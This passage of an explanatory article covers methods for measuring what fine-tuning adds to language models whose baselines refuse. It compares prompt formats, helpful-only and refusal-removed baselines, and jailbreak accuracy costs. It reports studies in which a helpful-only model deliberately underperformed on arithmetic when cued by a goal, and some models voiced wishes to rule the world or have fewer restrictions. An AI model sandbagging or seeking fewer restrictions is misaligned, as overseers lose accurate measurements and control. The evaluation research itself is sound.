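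The choice between the two formats can affect a model's score more than many kinds of fine-tuning. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, Llama 3 70B scored 93.7% in the multiple-choice format and 69.0% in the cloze format. Gu and colleagues tested 15 base models, and the eight weakest did little better than chance in the multiple-choice format but beat chance in the cloze format. These eight seem to have learned some of the science but not how to match an answer to its letter.

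Models can learn to answer by letter during training. An Olmo model scored at chance on multiple-choice questions until it had trained on about 400 billion tokens, although its cloze scores had already shown some knowledge. Fine-tuning a weak model on multiple-choice questions could likewise raise its score just by teaching it to use the letters. A tester can check for this by using both formats. If only the multiple-choice score improves, the model may have learned little besides the format.

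OLMES tests each model in both formats and keeps the higher score. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) follows this rule for its base models. The rule helps measure the abilities of both weak and strong models, but OLMES covers only multiple-choice tests and was designed for base models. It has no rule for comparing a base model with a chat model that answers in full sentences.

Reading probabilities keeps refusals out of the results, because the model never writes a response. But if a chat model would have begun with an apology, all four letters may have tiny probabilities, and their ranking may be a poor measure of the model's knowledge. The tester also needs access to the probabilities, which a company running a closed model may not provide.

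A high multiple-choice score doesn't show that a model can carry out a task. Recognizing the correct step in a laboratory protocol, for example, is easier than writing the protocol. An and colleagues had people rate responses to everyday instructions. The raters found almost none of the untuned Llama 3.1 8B's responses acceptable, but almost all of the model's responses acceptable after ordinary instruction training. Yet the untuned model averaged slightly higher on six standard benchmarks, with 59.9% compared with 56.2% for the trained model.

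### Does stating a legitimate purpose reduce refusals?

A small experiment from 2025 suggests that truthfully explaining in the prompt why researchers need an answer can make a model refuse more rather than less. *Saying “for AI safety research” made models refuse more on a harmless task* describes a test in which four chat models had to rewrite harmful questions as safe ones of the same length and technical level. The experimenter ran the same 100 items three times with each model.

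Adding the phrase "for AI safety research" increased refusals by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Gemini 2.5 Flash didn't refuse, but its output was incomplete or of lower quality. Claude 3.7 Sonnet completed the task in a mode that reasons before responding.

The experiment tested one phrase on one unusual task, and newer models have since replaced all four that it used. The results show that a tester can't assume an explanation will help, even when it is true, but they don't show that explanations usually increase refusals. An explanation might fail to help because words like "safety" make a request look more sensitive, but the experiment didn't test this.

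A statement of purpose could also distort a comparison of untuned and fine-tuned models, because fine-tuning may change how a model reacts to it. The safest way to use one is to run both models with and without it and count all non-answers. Counting only refusals would have missed the problem with Gemini 2.5 Flash.

### Choosing a prompt for each model

The best prompt for one model may be a poor one for another. *TraceLLM* (2026) studied prompts for deciding whether part of a software design fulfills a given requirement. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Gemini 1.5 Flash all did significantly better with prompts written for them than with a prompt reused from another model. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that changing the temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses words, moved scores by up to 15 points. They likewise recommend using the best setting for each model.

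But improving the prompt for only one model creates a new bias. If a researcher spends a week refining the fine-tuned model's prompt and gives the untuned model the first draft, the gain includes a week of prompt writing. The reverse can hide a real gain. Suppose a tester tries two prompts on both models and gets these scores:

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Untuned model | 20% | 45% |
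| Fine-tuned model | 50% | 48% |

The gain from fine-tuning is 30 points with prompt A and 3 points with prompt B. If each model gets its better prompt, the gain is 5 points, which is the best estimate here of what fine-tuning adds beyond good prompting. The 30-point gain still matters to anyone who must use prompt A.

The tester should try the same prompts on both models and use a separate set of practice questions to choose among the prompts. Choosing the best of many prompts by their scores on the test itself favors prompts that did well by luck, and a model tried with more prompts has more chances of a lucky score.

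Researchers also should not pick the best prompt separately for each question. In *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked each question in five equivalent wordings and compared pairs of models with nearly equal average success. For about half of the pairs, which model looked better depended on whether it had to succeed on at least one wording or on all five.

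Fine-tuning could produce a similar reversal. Suppose each question is asked in five wordings. An untuned model has a 50% chance of answering correctly each time, while a fine-tuned model gets half of the questions right in every wording and the other half wrong in every wording. Both average 50%. The untuned model scores about 97% if one correct answer in five is enough, but about 3% if all five must be correct. The fine-tuned model scores 50% under either rule.

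In this example, fine-tuning made the model more dependable on some questions, which is valuable to users, but it didn't enable the model to give answers it couldn't produce before. In *Reachability Is Not Realization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) also distinguish between the answers a model can reach and those it gives. In their tests the two did not always change together, and they recommend reporting both under the same conditions.

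Prompting has a further limit when the untuned model is a chat model trained to refuse. If it refuses many questions with every ordinary prompt, choosing the best prompt only reduces the number of refusals. Those that remain still lower its score, and the tester needs a different baseline to find out whether the model can answer those questions.

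## Which other model can serve as the baseline?

An evaluator who can't get enough answers from the untuned model can compare the fine-tuned model with something else. The main candidates are:

| Baseline | What it has in common with the fine-tuned model | What still differs |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful-only version of the untuned model | Design, pretraining and most later training | Any abilities that changed along with the refusals |
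| Refusal-removed version of the untuned model | All of the untuned model's training | Side effects of the edit |
| Matched control | The untuned model, and the method and amount of fine-tuning | The content of the fine-tuning data |
| Untuned model after task training that both models receive | The untuned model, and recent practice at the task | Whatever the fine-tuning taught that the shared training didn't |
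| A different model that doesn't refuse | The test | Design, size and training data |

### Versions of the untuned model that don't refuse

If a developer has a helpful-only version of the untuned model, it is usually the closest substitute. Bowen and colleagues call a model without any safety measures a "pre-mitigation model" and say it should be at least about as capable as the released model in subjects where the released model doesn't refuse. An evaluator can check this by giving both versions a test on, for example, harmless chemistry. If the released model scores 70% and the helpful-only version 60%, the two differ in more than their refusals. The helpful-only version's score on dangerous chemistry will then probably also understate the released model's ability in that subject.

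A developer can't always get a helpful-only version by using an earlier stage of training. Some developers teach refusals in the same round of training as other skills, so the model may never have had all its skills without also refusing requests. Bowen and colleagues say the developer must then build a helpful-only version specially for the tests. They also warn that companies use labels such as "low-refusal" and "without guardrails" without defining them, and that models Meta tested "without guardrails" still refused requests. The evaluator therefore needs to know how often the baseline refuses on the test itself.

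A model that never refuses may still perform below its full ability. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, a post from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists several possible reasons. A helpful-only model might keep some aversion to harmful tasks, imitate how a person would do a task when a better method is available, or "sandbag" (deliberately score low on a test).

Redwood Research expects an aversion to harm to show up across many tasks, so including some dangerous tasks in the helpful-only training should remove it. Sandbagging, however, could be limited to a few important tasks that this training never covers. To address this, a developer can fine-tune the model on the kind of task used in the test, but the model may learn the skill from that training. Its score then can't serve as a baseline, because it no longer measures what the model could do beforehand.

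People outside the company can rarely use a helpful-only version, but if the untuned model's weights are public, they can use a refusal-removed model instead. The edit comes after all the training, so this baseline keeps what the model learned, apart from any damage the edit does. The same check on a harmless test can reveal some of that damage.

### Training a control on another subject

Fine-tuning can change how a model responds regardless of the subject of its training data. The model may learn an answer format, or refuse less often because every training example contained an answer. Researchers can measure these general effects with a matched control, a second copy of the untuned model that is fine-tuned with the same settings and the same amount of data, but on a different subject.

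Suppose a researcher fine-tunes a model on 5,000 virology questions with worked answers, and its score on a virology test rises from 20% to 45%. A control trained on 5,000 geology questions of the same length and format scores 35% on the same test. Geology questions wouldn't have taught it virology, so 15 of the 25 points probably come from format, fewer refusals or other general effects. The remaining 10 points are a better estimate than the full 25 of what the virology content added.

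The cold models in the study by Ibrahim and colleagues come close to a matched control for tone, because they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. Llama-70B refused far fewer medical questions after warm training but slightly more after cold training, so the drop came from the warm tone rather than from fine-tuning on those conversations in general.

The control model must be trained on a subject far enough from the test that it learns none of the relevant content. A control trained on bacteriology might learn something useful about viruses, which would make the virology training look less effective than it was. But a control trained on poems would get no practice at answering exam questions, so the effect of that practice would be wrongly attributed to learning virology.

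Training on a sensitive subject can also change how often the model refuses. Virology training data may include answers to questions that the model used to refuse, while geology data contain no such questions. The virology model may then answer test questions that the control still refuses, so the difference between their scores again includes the effect of refusals. To avoid this, the researcher can make both copies from a version that doesn't refuse, then check that neither has started refusing after training.

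### Giving both models the same task training

An evaluator can also prepare both models for the test in the same way before comparing them. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) proposed this in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence* for comparing base models from different developers. They define "training on the test task" as using knowledge about a test to decide how to train a model. For instance, a developer might add multiple-choice questions to the pretraining data. The model doesn't see the test's own questions, so this isn't cheating, but it does give the model practice that other models lack.

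They examined 56 base models on two tests. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on a wide range of subjects, and GSM8K has math problems that take several steps. To separate the effect of practice from that of sheer scale, they fitted this equation to the scores:

accuracy = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r

Here C is the amount of computation used in pretraining, r is the score from random guessing, and c is the point at which models begin to beat guessing. The slope α is how quickly scores rise after that. N is 1 for models trained after November 2023, around when developers began to report practices of this kind, and 0 for older models. The researchers were mainly interested in θ, the advantage of newer models over older ones with the same amount of computation. It was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

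They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other tests for MMLU and about 600,000 math problems for GSM8K. Afterward, θ was small and not statistically significant on either test. The older models had improved much more than the newer ones. The Pythia models, which had done no better than guessing, now improved with scale much as Llama 2 and Qwen 1.5 did.

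To test the method, the researchers gave copies of the older models a head start by fine-tuning them on the task data. The copies then outscored the originals by slightly more than the newer models had. When both groups received further task training, the difference vanished. The originals aren't a matched control, since they got no training at first, but the experiment shows that equal training can cancel an advantage known to come from earlier training on the task.

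#### Format or knowledge?

On MMLU, the older models seem to have caught up by learning the multiple-choice format. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used the cloze format, which compares the probabilities of the answers' full text, the newer models had no significant advantage even before any extra training. The newer models also had no advantage on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in the cloze format. Rewriting those questions as multiple choice gave the newer models a large advantage, which equal training removed.

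GSM8K has no answer options to compare in this way. The older models may have learned some mathematics from 600,000 problems. If so, their scores after training overstate what they could do before it.

The method also assumes that extra practice eventually stops helping and that every model gets enough to reach that point. Otherwise, a model with a head start may keep part of it. On five harder tests, the gap between newer and older models shrank after the same training but stayed significant on two, MMLU-Pro and the hardest problems in a math test called MATH. MMLU-Pro offers ten answers per question, while most of the training questions had four. When the researchers cut each MMLU-Pro question to four answers, the remaining gap fell from 2.4 to 1.6 points and was no longer significant. The training data should therefore resemble the test in format.

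#### Does it deal with refusals?

The researchers found a similar pattern in 36 chat models and others tuned to follow instructions, but they did not measure refusals. MMLU and GSM8K consist mostly of ordinary exam questions, so refusals were probably rare. Practice at answering questions in a test's format may well reduce refusals on that test, but an evaluator would have to count refusals in both models afterward to check. If the practice questions are all harmless, a chat model could learn the format and still refuse sensitive questions on the test.

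Equal training can also hide a real gain. Suppose a company fine-tunes a model on 5,000 legal questions, and an evaluator then trains both the original and the fine-tuned model on 100,000 more. If both end up with the same score, the company's training may still have worked, but the evaluator's larger dataset taught the original model the same things. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2026) therefore recommends testing models as they are to measure how well they perform without further training, and training them equally to measure how well they can perform after adaptation.

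Zhang and colleagues' paper is about ranking models. Kendall's τ measures how similarly two tests rank models. It is the share of model pairs that both tests put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Zhang (2026) reports an average τ of 0.52 across 61 models and 24 tests without extra training. If there are no ties, two tests with that τ disagree about which model is better in 24% of pairs. After equal training, Zhang and colleagues found near-perfect agreement among rankings of models from the same family, and they recommend making such training a standard part of testing.

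#### Equal training with a single solved example

Suitable training data can be hard to find, and the choice of data affects the result. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) fine-tuned a small math model on 1,000 examples from each of four datasets, and its accuracy on MATH500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset. They propose a method that needs only one question with a known answer.

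The method uses reinforcement learning in two stages. The model first practices on the one solved question, which teaches it the format. It then answers each test question many times and gets a reward whenever its answer matches the most common one. The researchers use the test questions but not their correct answers. They also trained several models on half of MATH500 and tested them on the other half, to check that the method wasn't just fitting the model to the test. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

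They applied the method to Qwen2.5-Math-7B and to several models that others had fine-tuned from it. The fine-tuned models' published scores averaged 27.07 points above the base model's, but this gap almost disappeared when all the models received the same preparation. Models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model whose responses they had learned from, kept an advantage.

Wang and Heckel suggest that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. The single solved question can't have taught the base model much mathematics, which supports their view. But the second stage is reinforcement learning on math problems, so the base model may have received a short version of the training the other models already had. Wang and Heckel also took the base model's original score from Liu and colleagues, whose experiments with templates showed how much that score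 depends on the prompt. Better prompting might have closed some of the gap without any training.

The method failed on a test of medical diagnosis when the researchers skipped the solved question. A small Qwen model learned to answer "appendicitis" 99.93% of the time, because its answers only had to match each other to earn the reward. A model that refuses most questions might fail in a similar way, since it would give few answers to vote on. Majority voting also doesn't suit tasks such as writing code, where correct answers can take many forms, and long-form biology questions would probably have the same problem.

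Equal training takes much more computing time than ordinary testing. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues used about 10,000 hours of processor time to fine-tune their models and 400 to test them. In a trial with one small model, Wang and Heckel's method took 6.6 times as long as testing alone, compared with 32 times for ordinary fine-tuning.

### Using a different model

A different model that seldom refuses is the easiest baseline to obtain, but the comparison then holds only the test constant. The apparent gain from fine-tuning can depend on which model is chosen. In the protein study by Quan and colleagues, success rates among the models that never refused ranged from 0.0% to 24.4%. A fine-tuned model that succeeded 25% of the time would seem to have gained 25 percentage points over the weakest of them but only 0.6 over the strongest.

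Using a model from the same family, with the same design and pretraining data, reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. A comparison with another model can't isolate what the model learned from fine-tuning. It is useful for testing whether a fine-tuned model can do more than the models people can already download. The right baseline for that test is the strongest available model, given the same tools and the same effort to get good answers.

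### Splitting a gain into two parts

Three versions of one model are enough to separate the effect of losing refusals from the effect of task training:

| Version | Refusals removed | Task training | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | No | 5% |
| B | Yes | No | 30% |
| C | Yes | Yes | 50% |

The total gain divides exactly:

C − A = (B − A) + (C − B)

Here the total difference is 45 points (C − A). Removing refusals accounts for 25 of them (B − A) and the task training for 20 (C − B). Someone who tested only A and C would have credited the task training with all 45. In the gpt-oss study, the anti-refusal version served as B.

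C needs the same refusal removal as B, or the 20 points will not measure the effect of training alone. Suppose C would score 50% if it answered every question, but it refuses 40% of them, and these are no harder than the rest. It then scores 30%, the same as B, and the training appears to have had no effect. The method of removal should also be the same. If an edit lowers B's accuracy by 4 points and the researcher makes C without that edit, the measured gain from training will be 4 points too large.

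The simplest approach is to give B the task training and call the result C. The researcher should then count refusals again, because even harmless training data can bring them back, as the mathematics conversations did in some of Khursheed and colleagues' base models.

#### Why the order matters

The split above removes the refusals first and then adds the training. A researcher could also add the training first, which requires a fourth version, D, with task training but no refusal removal. The training's contribution is then D − A, and the contribution of refusal removal is C − D.

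Suppose A is right on 30% of the questions it answers but refuses five-sixths of the test, which gives its score of 5%. Suppose also that the refused questions are no harder than the others. If the task training raises accuracy to 50% but leaves the refusals alone, D scores only 8.3%, because users still see one answer in six. If the training also happens to stop the refusals, D scores 50% and there is nothing left to remove. The credit for the same 45 points changes accordingly:

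| Order of the steps | Removing refusals | Task training |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals removed first | 25 points | 20 points |
| Training first, refusals unchanged | 41.7 points | 3.3 points |
| Training first, refusals stop | 0 points | 45 points |

The effects of the two changes multiply, so better knowledge adds little to the score of a model that refuses almost everything, and removing refusals adds more when the model knows more. The formula given at the start for splitting a gain corresponds to the middle row, because it counts better answers only on the share of questions that the untuned model attempted.

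A researcher could average the credit over the two orders. With unchanged refusals, this gives 33.3 points to the removal and 11.7 to the training. The average treats the steps evenly, but it isn't a comparison between any two actual models. C − B is the better measure of what the model learned from training, because both models answer the questions.

Removing refusals before the task training may also produce a different model from removing them afterward, even with the same data and the same edit. A researcher with enough resources can build C both ways and compare the scores.

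B's score is used in both parts of the split, so an error in it moves points from one part to the other. On a test of 100 questions, a score of 30% has a margin of error of about 9 points either way. With that error alone, the training could have added anywhere from 11 to 29 points. B therefore needs at least as many questions and repeated runs as the other two versions. A matched control made from B can further divide the 20 points into the effect of the subject matter and the general effect of fine-tuning.

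### Performance gap recovered

Researchers sometimes report a gain as a share of the distance to a stronger model. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, called this the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (tuned − weak) / (strong − weak)

"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" examines whether people could one day supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, using a small model in place of the people. The small model, fine-tuned on correct answers, gave the "weak" score. A much larger model gave the "tuned" score when trained on the small model's imperfect answers, and the "strong" score when trained on the correct answers instead. The performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0 if the large model did no better than its supervisor, and 1 if it did as well as if it had learned from correct answers. With a supervisor at the level of GPT-2, GPT-4 typically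 recovered about half of the gap on language tasks, and nearly 80% when the training also encouraged confident predictions.

In that experiment, the weak score came from a separate, smaller model that had practiced the task. The formula becomes more vulnerable to refusals if a researcher uses the untuned version of the fine-tuned model as the weak baseline. Take the scores of A, B and C from the previous example, written as 0.05, 0.30 and 0.50, and a strong model that scores 0.80:

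| Weak baseline | Calculation | PGR |
|---|---|---|
| A, which refuses | (0.50 − 0.05) / (0.80 − 0.05) | 60% |
| B, refusals removed | (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.80 − 0.30) | 40% |

The fine-tuned model is equally far from the strong model in both cases. Another way to write the formula makes the reason clearer:

PGR = 1 − (strong − tuned) / (strong − weak)

The distance still to go is 0.30 with either baseline, but a low baseline makes the whole distance longer, so the remaining part is a smaller share of it. With a low baseline, even a model that learned nothing from the task training would seem to have made progress. If C scored 0.30, the same as B, its PGR would be 33% against A and 0% against B.

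Refusals by the strong model also inflate the PGR. If the strong model refused a quarter of the questions, its score would fall from 0.80 to 0.60, and the PGR against B would rise from 40% to 67% without any change in the fine-tuned model. The weak, tuned and strong scores should therefore all come from models that seldom refuse. The chemistry study *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning on Safeguarded Outputs* (Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues, January 2026) used models with refusals removed as its weak baseline.

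### Matching the baseline to the question

The best baseline depends on what the evaluator wants to find out:

| Question | Baseline | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| How much more useful is the fine-tuned model to ordinary users? | The untuned model as released | Refusals count as failures for both models |
| What did the fine-tuning teach about a subject that the untuned model refuses? | A helpful-only or refusal-removed version | The fine-tuned model had the same refusal removal |
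| Did the content of the training data cause the gain? | A matched control | The two models refuse about equally often |
| Does the fine-tuned model still have an advantage once both have practiced the task? | The untuned model after the same task training | There was enough practice, in the test's own format |
| Can the fine-tuned model do more than models people can already get? | The strongest other model available | Both models had the same tools and effort |
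| How much of the distance to a stronger model did the task training close? | A version of the untuned model that doesn't refuse | The stronger model doesn't refuse either |

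## Does removing refusals change the ability being measured?

A baseline that doesn't refuse is fair only if it is exactly as capable as the untuned model. The method used to stop the refusals may also make the answers worse, and the evaluator will then credit fine-tuning with the difference.

Suppose an untuned model would get 60% of a test right if it answered every question. A tester finds a way to make it answer, but a quarter of the correct answers are lost in the process, so it scores 45%. A fine-tuned model that has learned nothing and scores 60% will seem to have gained 15 points. In general:

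false gain = true accuracy × share of correct answers lost

If the training that removes refusals also teaches the model something about the subject, the baseline will be too high and the measured gain will be smaller than the real one.

### Isolating the cost of a jailbreak

A jailbreak gets a chat model to answer by changing the prompt, but the change may also make the question harder to understand. Comparing the model's answers with and without the jailbreak can't show whether this happened, because the model refuses without it. *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) solved this problem in two ways.

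Their first experiment used Dolphin, an open model that other developers had trained to drop its safety behavior. The researchers gave it 313 harmful requests, each combined with 37 different jailbreaks. Dolphin would have answered anyway, so the jailbreaks couldn't make it more willing, and any difference in quality between them had to come from their effect on its ability. An automated grader scored each response:

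score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise, and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1.

In their second experiment, they attached the same jailbreaks to 171 harmless questions from MMLU and gave them to GPT-4o, an ordinary chat model. GPT-4o had no reason to refuse these questions, so here too a lower score meant worse answers.

In both experiments, the jailbreaks that were best at getting ordinary chat models to answer harmful requests tended to lower scores, both Dolphin's and GPT-4o's accuracy. Each experiment makes up for a weakness in the other. Dolphin answered the dangerous questions that matter, but it isn't the kind of model whose refusals a tester wants to get round. GPT-4o is, but its questions were harmless and multiple-choice, and a score on 171 questions is uncertain by about 6 points either way.

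Souly and colleagues also explain that earlier researchers overlooked the problem because many of them counted a jailbreak as successful if the model didn't refuse, even if its answer was useless. Five people rated 1,361 responses for usefulness on a scale from 0 to 1, and a simple search for refusal phrases gave scores that were on average 0.48 higher than theirs. An evaluator therefore can't assume that the untuned model is a fair baseline just because it has been made to answer.

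### How large is the jailbreak tax?

Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, measured the loss in models that did refuse. They needed questions that a model would refuse but whose answers they could check, so they used a system-prompt instruction or fine-tuning to make Llama 3.1 models refuse mathematics and biology questions. The 70-billion-parameter model refused 99.6% of a set of grade-school math problems with the instruction and 95.5% after fine-tuning. The original model answered the same problems, so the researchers could measure its true accuracy.

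They define the jailbreak tax as the share of that accuracy that disappears:

jailbreak tax = (original accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / original accuracy

Jailbroken accuracy covers only the questions the model answered after the jailbreak. The original 70-billion-parameter model solved 93.9% of the math problems. The most damaging jailbreak reduced accuracy by a relative 91%, so the model got only about 8% of its answers right.

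Across the experiments, the loss of accuracy ranged from almost nothing to 92%. Canceling the instruction to refuse reduced accuracy only slightly, as did fine-tuning the model to answer again. The largest losses came from jailbreaks in which a second model rewrites the request. A jailbreak's success rate was a poor predictor of how much it damaged the answers, so a tester can't find the least damaging one by looking for the lowest refusal rate.

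A model taught to refuse arithmetic is somewhat artificial, so the researchers also tested the safety training that Claude 3.5 Haiku already had. They reworded math problems to mention subjects such as weapons, and the model refused 92.8% of them. To check that the rewording hadn't made the problems harder, they wrote a second version about unicorns and magic potions and kept only the problems the model could solve in that form. Jailbreaks then reduced the model's accuracy by up to 26%.

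Like any score that leaves out refusals, the formula can mislead when the answered questions differ in difficulty from the refused ones. One jailbreak with a low tax got answers to fewer than 20% of the biology questions. If those questions were easier than the rest, the true loss was larger than the reported one.

### Do more capable models lose less?

Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found no sign that larger models lost less performance when jailbroken. The drop in performance stayed large for most jailbreaks.

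*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a newer and larger study, reached the opposite conclusion. The researchers, who work at Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models. Like the GPT-4o experiment, theirs used harmless questions, taken from five multiple-choice tests of biology and other sciences. They tried ten prompt styles both with each jailbreak and without one, and kept the best score in each case.

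The table gives accuracy on two of the tests. The last column is the average share of accuracy lost on all five, calculated from the scores in the study:

| Model | Graduate-level science, normal → jailbroken | Biology knowledge, normal → jailbroken | Average loss on five tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 64.6% → 39.1% | 82.2% → 55.1% | 33.1% |
| Sonnet 4 | 70.2% → 51.4% | 85.5% → 73.8% | 24.3% |
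| Sonnet 4.5 | 74.2% → 56.6% | 86.4% → 77.8% | 18.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 83.3% → 68.5% | 88.5% → 82.4% | 11.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | 85.9% → 70.9% | 88.7% → 83.5% | 11.4% |
| Opus 4.6, maximum reasoning | 92.4% → 87.3% | 89.9% → 87.8% | 7.7% |

Most of the remaining loss in the last row comes from one test, on planning DNA cloning experiments, where accuracy fell from 97.0% to 73.2%. The average loss on the other four tests was about 3.5%. The cloning scores are consistent with a set of only 33 questions, and the 97.0% is the best result from ten prompt styles, so it may be partly due to luck.

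The type of jailbreak probably explains part of the disagreement with the earlier study. Of the 28 jailbreaks, 19 disguise the question in some kind of code, which gives a more capable model an advantage. Zhu and colleagues read through transcripts and found that Opus 4.5 could decode several disguises that Haiku 4.5 could not. Greater capability would help less if a second model had rewritten the question and dropped something needed to answer it, which may have happened in the earlier study. The two studies also used different model families, and Zhu and colleagues tested only Claude.

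So the losses of up to 92% are a poor guide to what jailbreaks do to the strongest models of 2026. But much research on fine-tuning uses small open models, and a large loss is still plausible for those, since even Haiku 4.5 lost a third of its accuracy.

The loss may also be larger on long tasks. In a preliminary experiment, Zhu and colleagues gave a helpful-only version of Opus 4.6 30 open-ended biology tasks that involved searching the web and delegating work to other copies of the model. Without a jailbreak, it scored 58.6%. Nine jailbreaks reduced this by 40% on average, with individual losses from 1.7% to 75.6%. These figures are rough because the researchers had to adapt the jailbreaks to the tasks and the model followed the coded formats only part of the time. They attributed one of the large losses to the jailbreak interfering with the task's instructions rather than to a drop in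 ability.

#### Using the same jailbreak on both models

Using the same jailbreaks on the untuned and the fine-tuned model can fail to cancel the tax, because the jailbreaks may lower one model's score more than the other's. In the table, Haiku 4.5 normally scores 7.7 points below Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning on the biology knowledge test, but with the jailbreaks the gap is 32.7 points. The two models differ only modestly in what they know about biology, so most of the larger gap comes from Haiku 4.5 coping less well with disguised questions.

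Fine-tuning can also change how much a jailbreak lowers a model's score. If it makes the model better at following complicated instructions, the jailbreak will lower its score less, and its biology score will rise even if it learned no biology. If only the untuned model needs a jailbreak, the error is the full amount by which the jailbreak lowers that model's score. A model like Haiku 4.5 that scored 39.1% on the science test with jailbreaks before fine-tuning, and 64.6% when asked plainly afterward, would appear to have gained 25.5 points even if it had learned no science.

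### What does editing cost an open model?

A model with its refusals removed can be given the question in its ordinary form, so it doesn't have to decode anything. But removing refusals changes the model and may also damage its abilities.

Young also ran five tests of knowledge, reasoning, instruction following and programming on the 42 edited models from the earlier comparison of refusal detectors. The average change from the original model ranged from −4.2 to +0.9 points. Young treats differences of 1 or 2 points on a single test as noise, so many of these models show no clear damage. Young also tested eight edited models published by other people, and the four that refused less than Young's best versions stayed within 1 point of the originals on average.

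An edit that removes refusals can still badly damage a model's abilities. Young tried an adjusted version of one method on four models, and on Gemma 4 31B it lowered the average score by 21.4 points. Scores on two programming tests fell by 53.0 and 33.6 points, and those on the knowledge and instruction-following tests fell by about 10 each. The score on the fifth test hardly changed, so an evaluator who used only that test would have missed the damage.

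An older comparison, Young's *Comparative Analysis of LLM Abliteration Methods* (2025), also found that the effect on ability depends on the tool and the model. Changes in GSM8K math scores ranged from +1.5 to −18.8 points. Two of the four editing tools lowered scores by less than half a point on average across three models.

Removing a random direction from a model can help show whether a drop in accuracy comes from removing refusals or from altering the model at all. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) made this comparison on 1,000 MMLU questions. In six models, removing the refusal direction changed accuracy by at most 2.1 points, and removing a random direction changed it by at most 0.6. Qwen3-32B had the largest drop, from 74.7% to 72.6%, and scored 74.8% with a random direction removed. Removing refusals may slightly reduce accuracy, but a difference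 of 2 points on 1,000 questions could easily be chance.

#### A measure that can miss the damage

Editing tools often estimate the damage with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities has moved from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ P(i) ln [P(i) / Q(i)]

P(i) and Q(i) are the probabilities that the original and edited models give to token i. The result is zero if both models give every token the same probability. To save time, the tools usually compare the models only on the first token of each response to some harmless prompts.

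A model can start its answer normally and go wrong later. Among 56 modified models in Young's newer study, first-token divergence had almost no relation to the change in ability (a correlation of −0.03). Divergence measured over whole answers had a stronger correlation, −0.48, but left much of the variation unexplained. A low divergence therefore can't replace a test of ability.

#### Are edited models less truthful?

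TruthfulQA is a test of questions with popular but false answers, such as whether juice fasts detoxify the body. The models that Arditi and colleagues edited lost up to 3.5 points on it, although their other scores barely changed.

Informal measurements posted on forums in 2026 suggest that the drop in scores can be larger. One person tested an edited version of Qwen3.5-27B with about 216,000 downloads. Its MMLU score was only 0.7 points below the original's, but its scores on two multiple-choice forms of TruthfulQA were 5.8 and 6.9 points lower. The publisher describes this version as a crude proof of concept, so a more careful edit might have lowered the scores less.

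Another experimenter edited models more carefully and had three of them answer 790 TruthfulQA questions in their own words. The share of answers containing a falsehood rose from 18.6% to 30.6% in a Qwen model and from 42.2% to 47.7% in a Llama model, but did not rise in a Gemma model. The Qwen model seemed to have kept its knowledge, because a simple classifier using its activations could still separate true statements from false ones about as well as before. A comment under *(Mis)generalization of Helpful-Only Fine-tuning* describes the same pattern.

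These results are tentative because the experimenter edited each model only once, and the language models that judged the answers agreed only moderately with human labels. But the results would make sense if the edit removed some of the model's general reluctance to make claims as well as its reluctance to help with harmful requests. An edited model might then invent a detail where the original would have said that nobody knows, and so score lower on a test that penalizes wrong answers.

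### Can a helpful-only model be trusted as a baseline?

Training a model to be helpful-only can change its behavior in many ways at once. Khursheed and colleagues found problems in all five models they examined: helpful-only versions of Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5; Jinx 32B, a helpful-only version of Qwen3-32B; and a refusal-removed version of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B.

The helpful-only Sonnet 4.5 still often refused harmful requests, and Opus 4.5 did so to a lesser extent. These refusals can bring back the false gain that the substitute was supposed to remove. Sonnet 4.5 and Jinx also tended to disown a harmful answer when the user asked about it afterward, so a model might withdraw a correct answer on a test with several turns.

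The helpful-only Opus 4.5 deliberately underperformed on simple arithmetic much more often than the ordinary Opus 4.5 when researchers included information suggesting that a high score would interfere with a goal set by the system prompt. The ordinary model often recognized the set-up as a test and ignored it, while the helpful-only version put the assigned goal ahead of accuracy. The other helpful-only models underperformed about as often as their ordinary versions, or less. An evaluator should therefore check the prompt for anything that could give the model a reason to underperform, though this result doesn't mean that Opus 4.5 would do badly on a plain biology test without such a reason.

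Most of the models also agreed too readily with users, including those who described delusions. This tendency would lower the baseline's accuracy on a medical test in which users state mistaken beliefs, as they do in some questions from the study of warm models.

Three of the models showed some broader misalignment, meaning harmful behavior that nobody had asked for. Jinx was the worst, suggesting that users do dangerous or criminal things and sometimes saying that it wanted to rule the world. Sonnet 4 showed milder signs much more rarely, usually by saying it wanted fewer restrictions. An evaluator can't conclude from a wrong answer that a model like Jinx lacks the relevant knowledge, because it may give bad advice even when it has that knowledge.

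#### Answers that replace refusals

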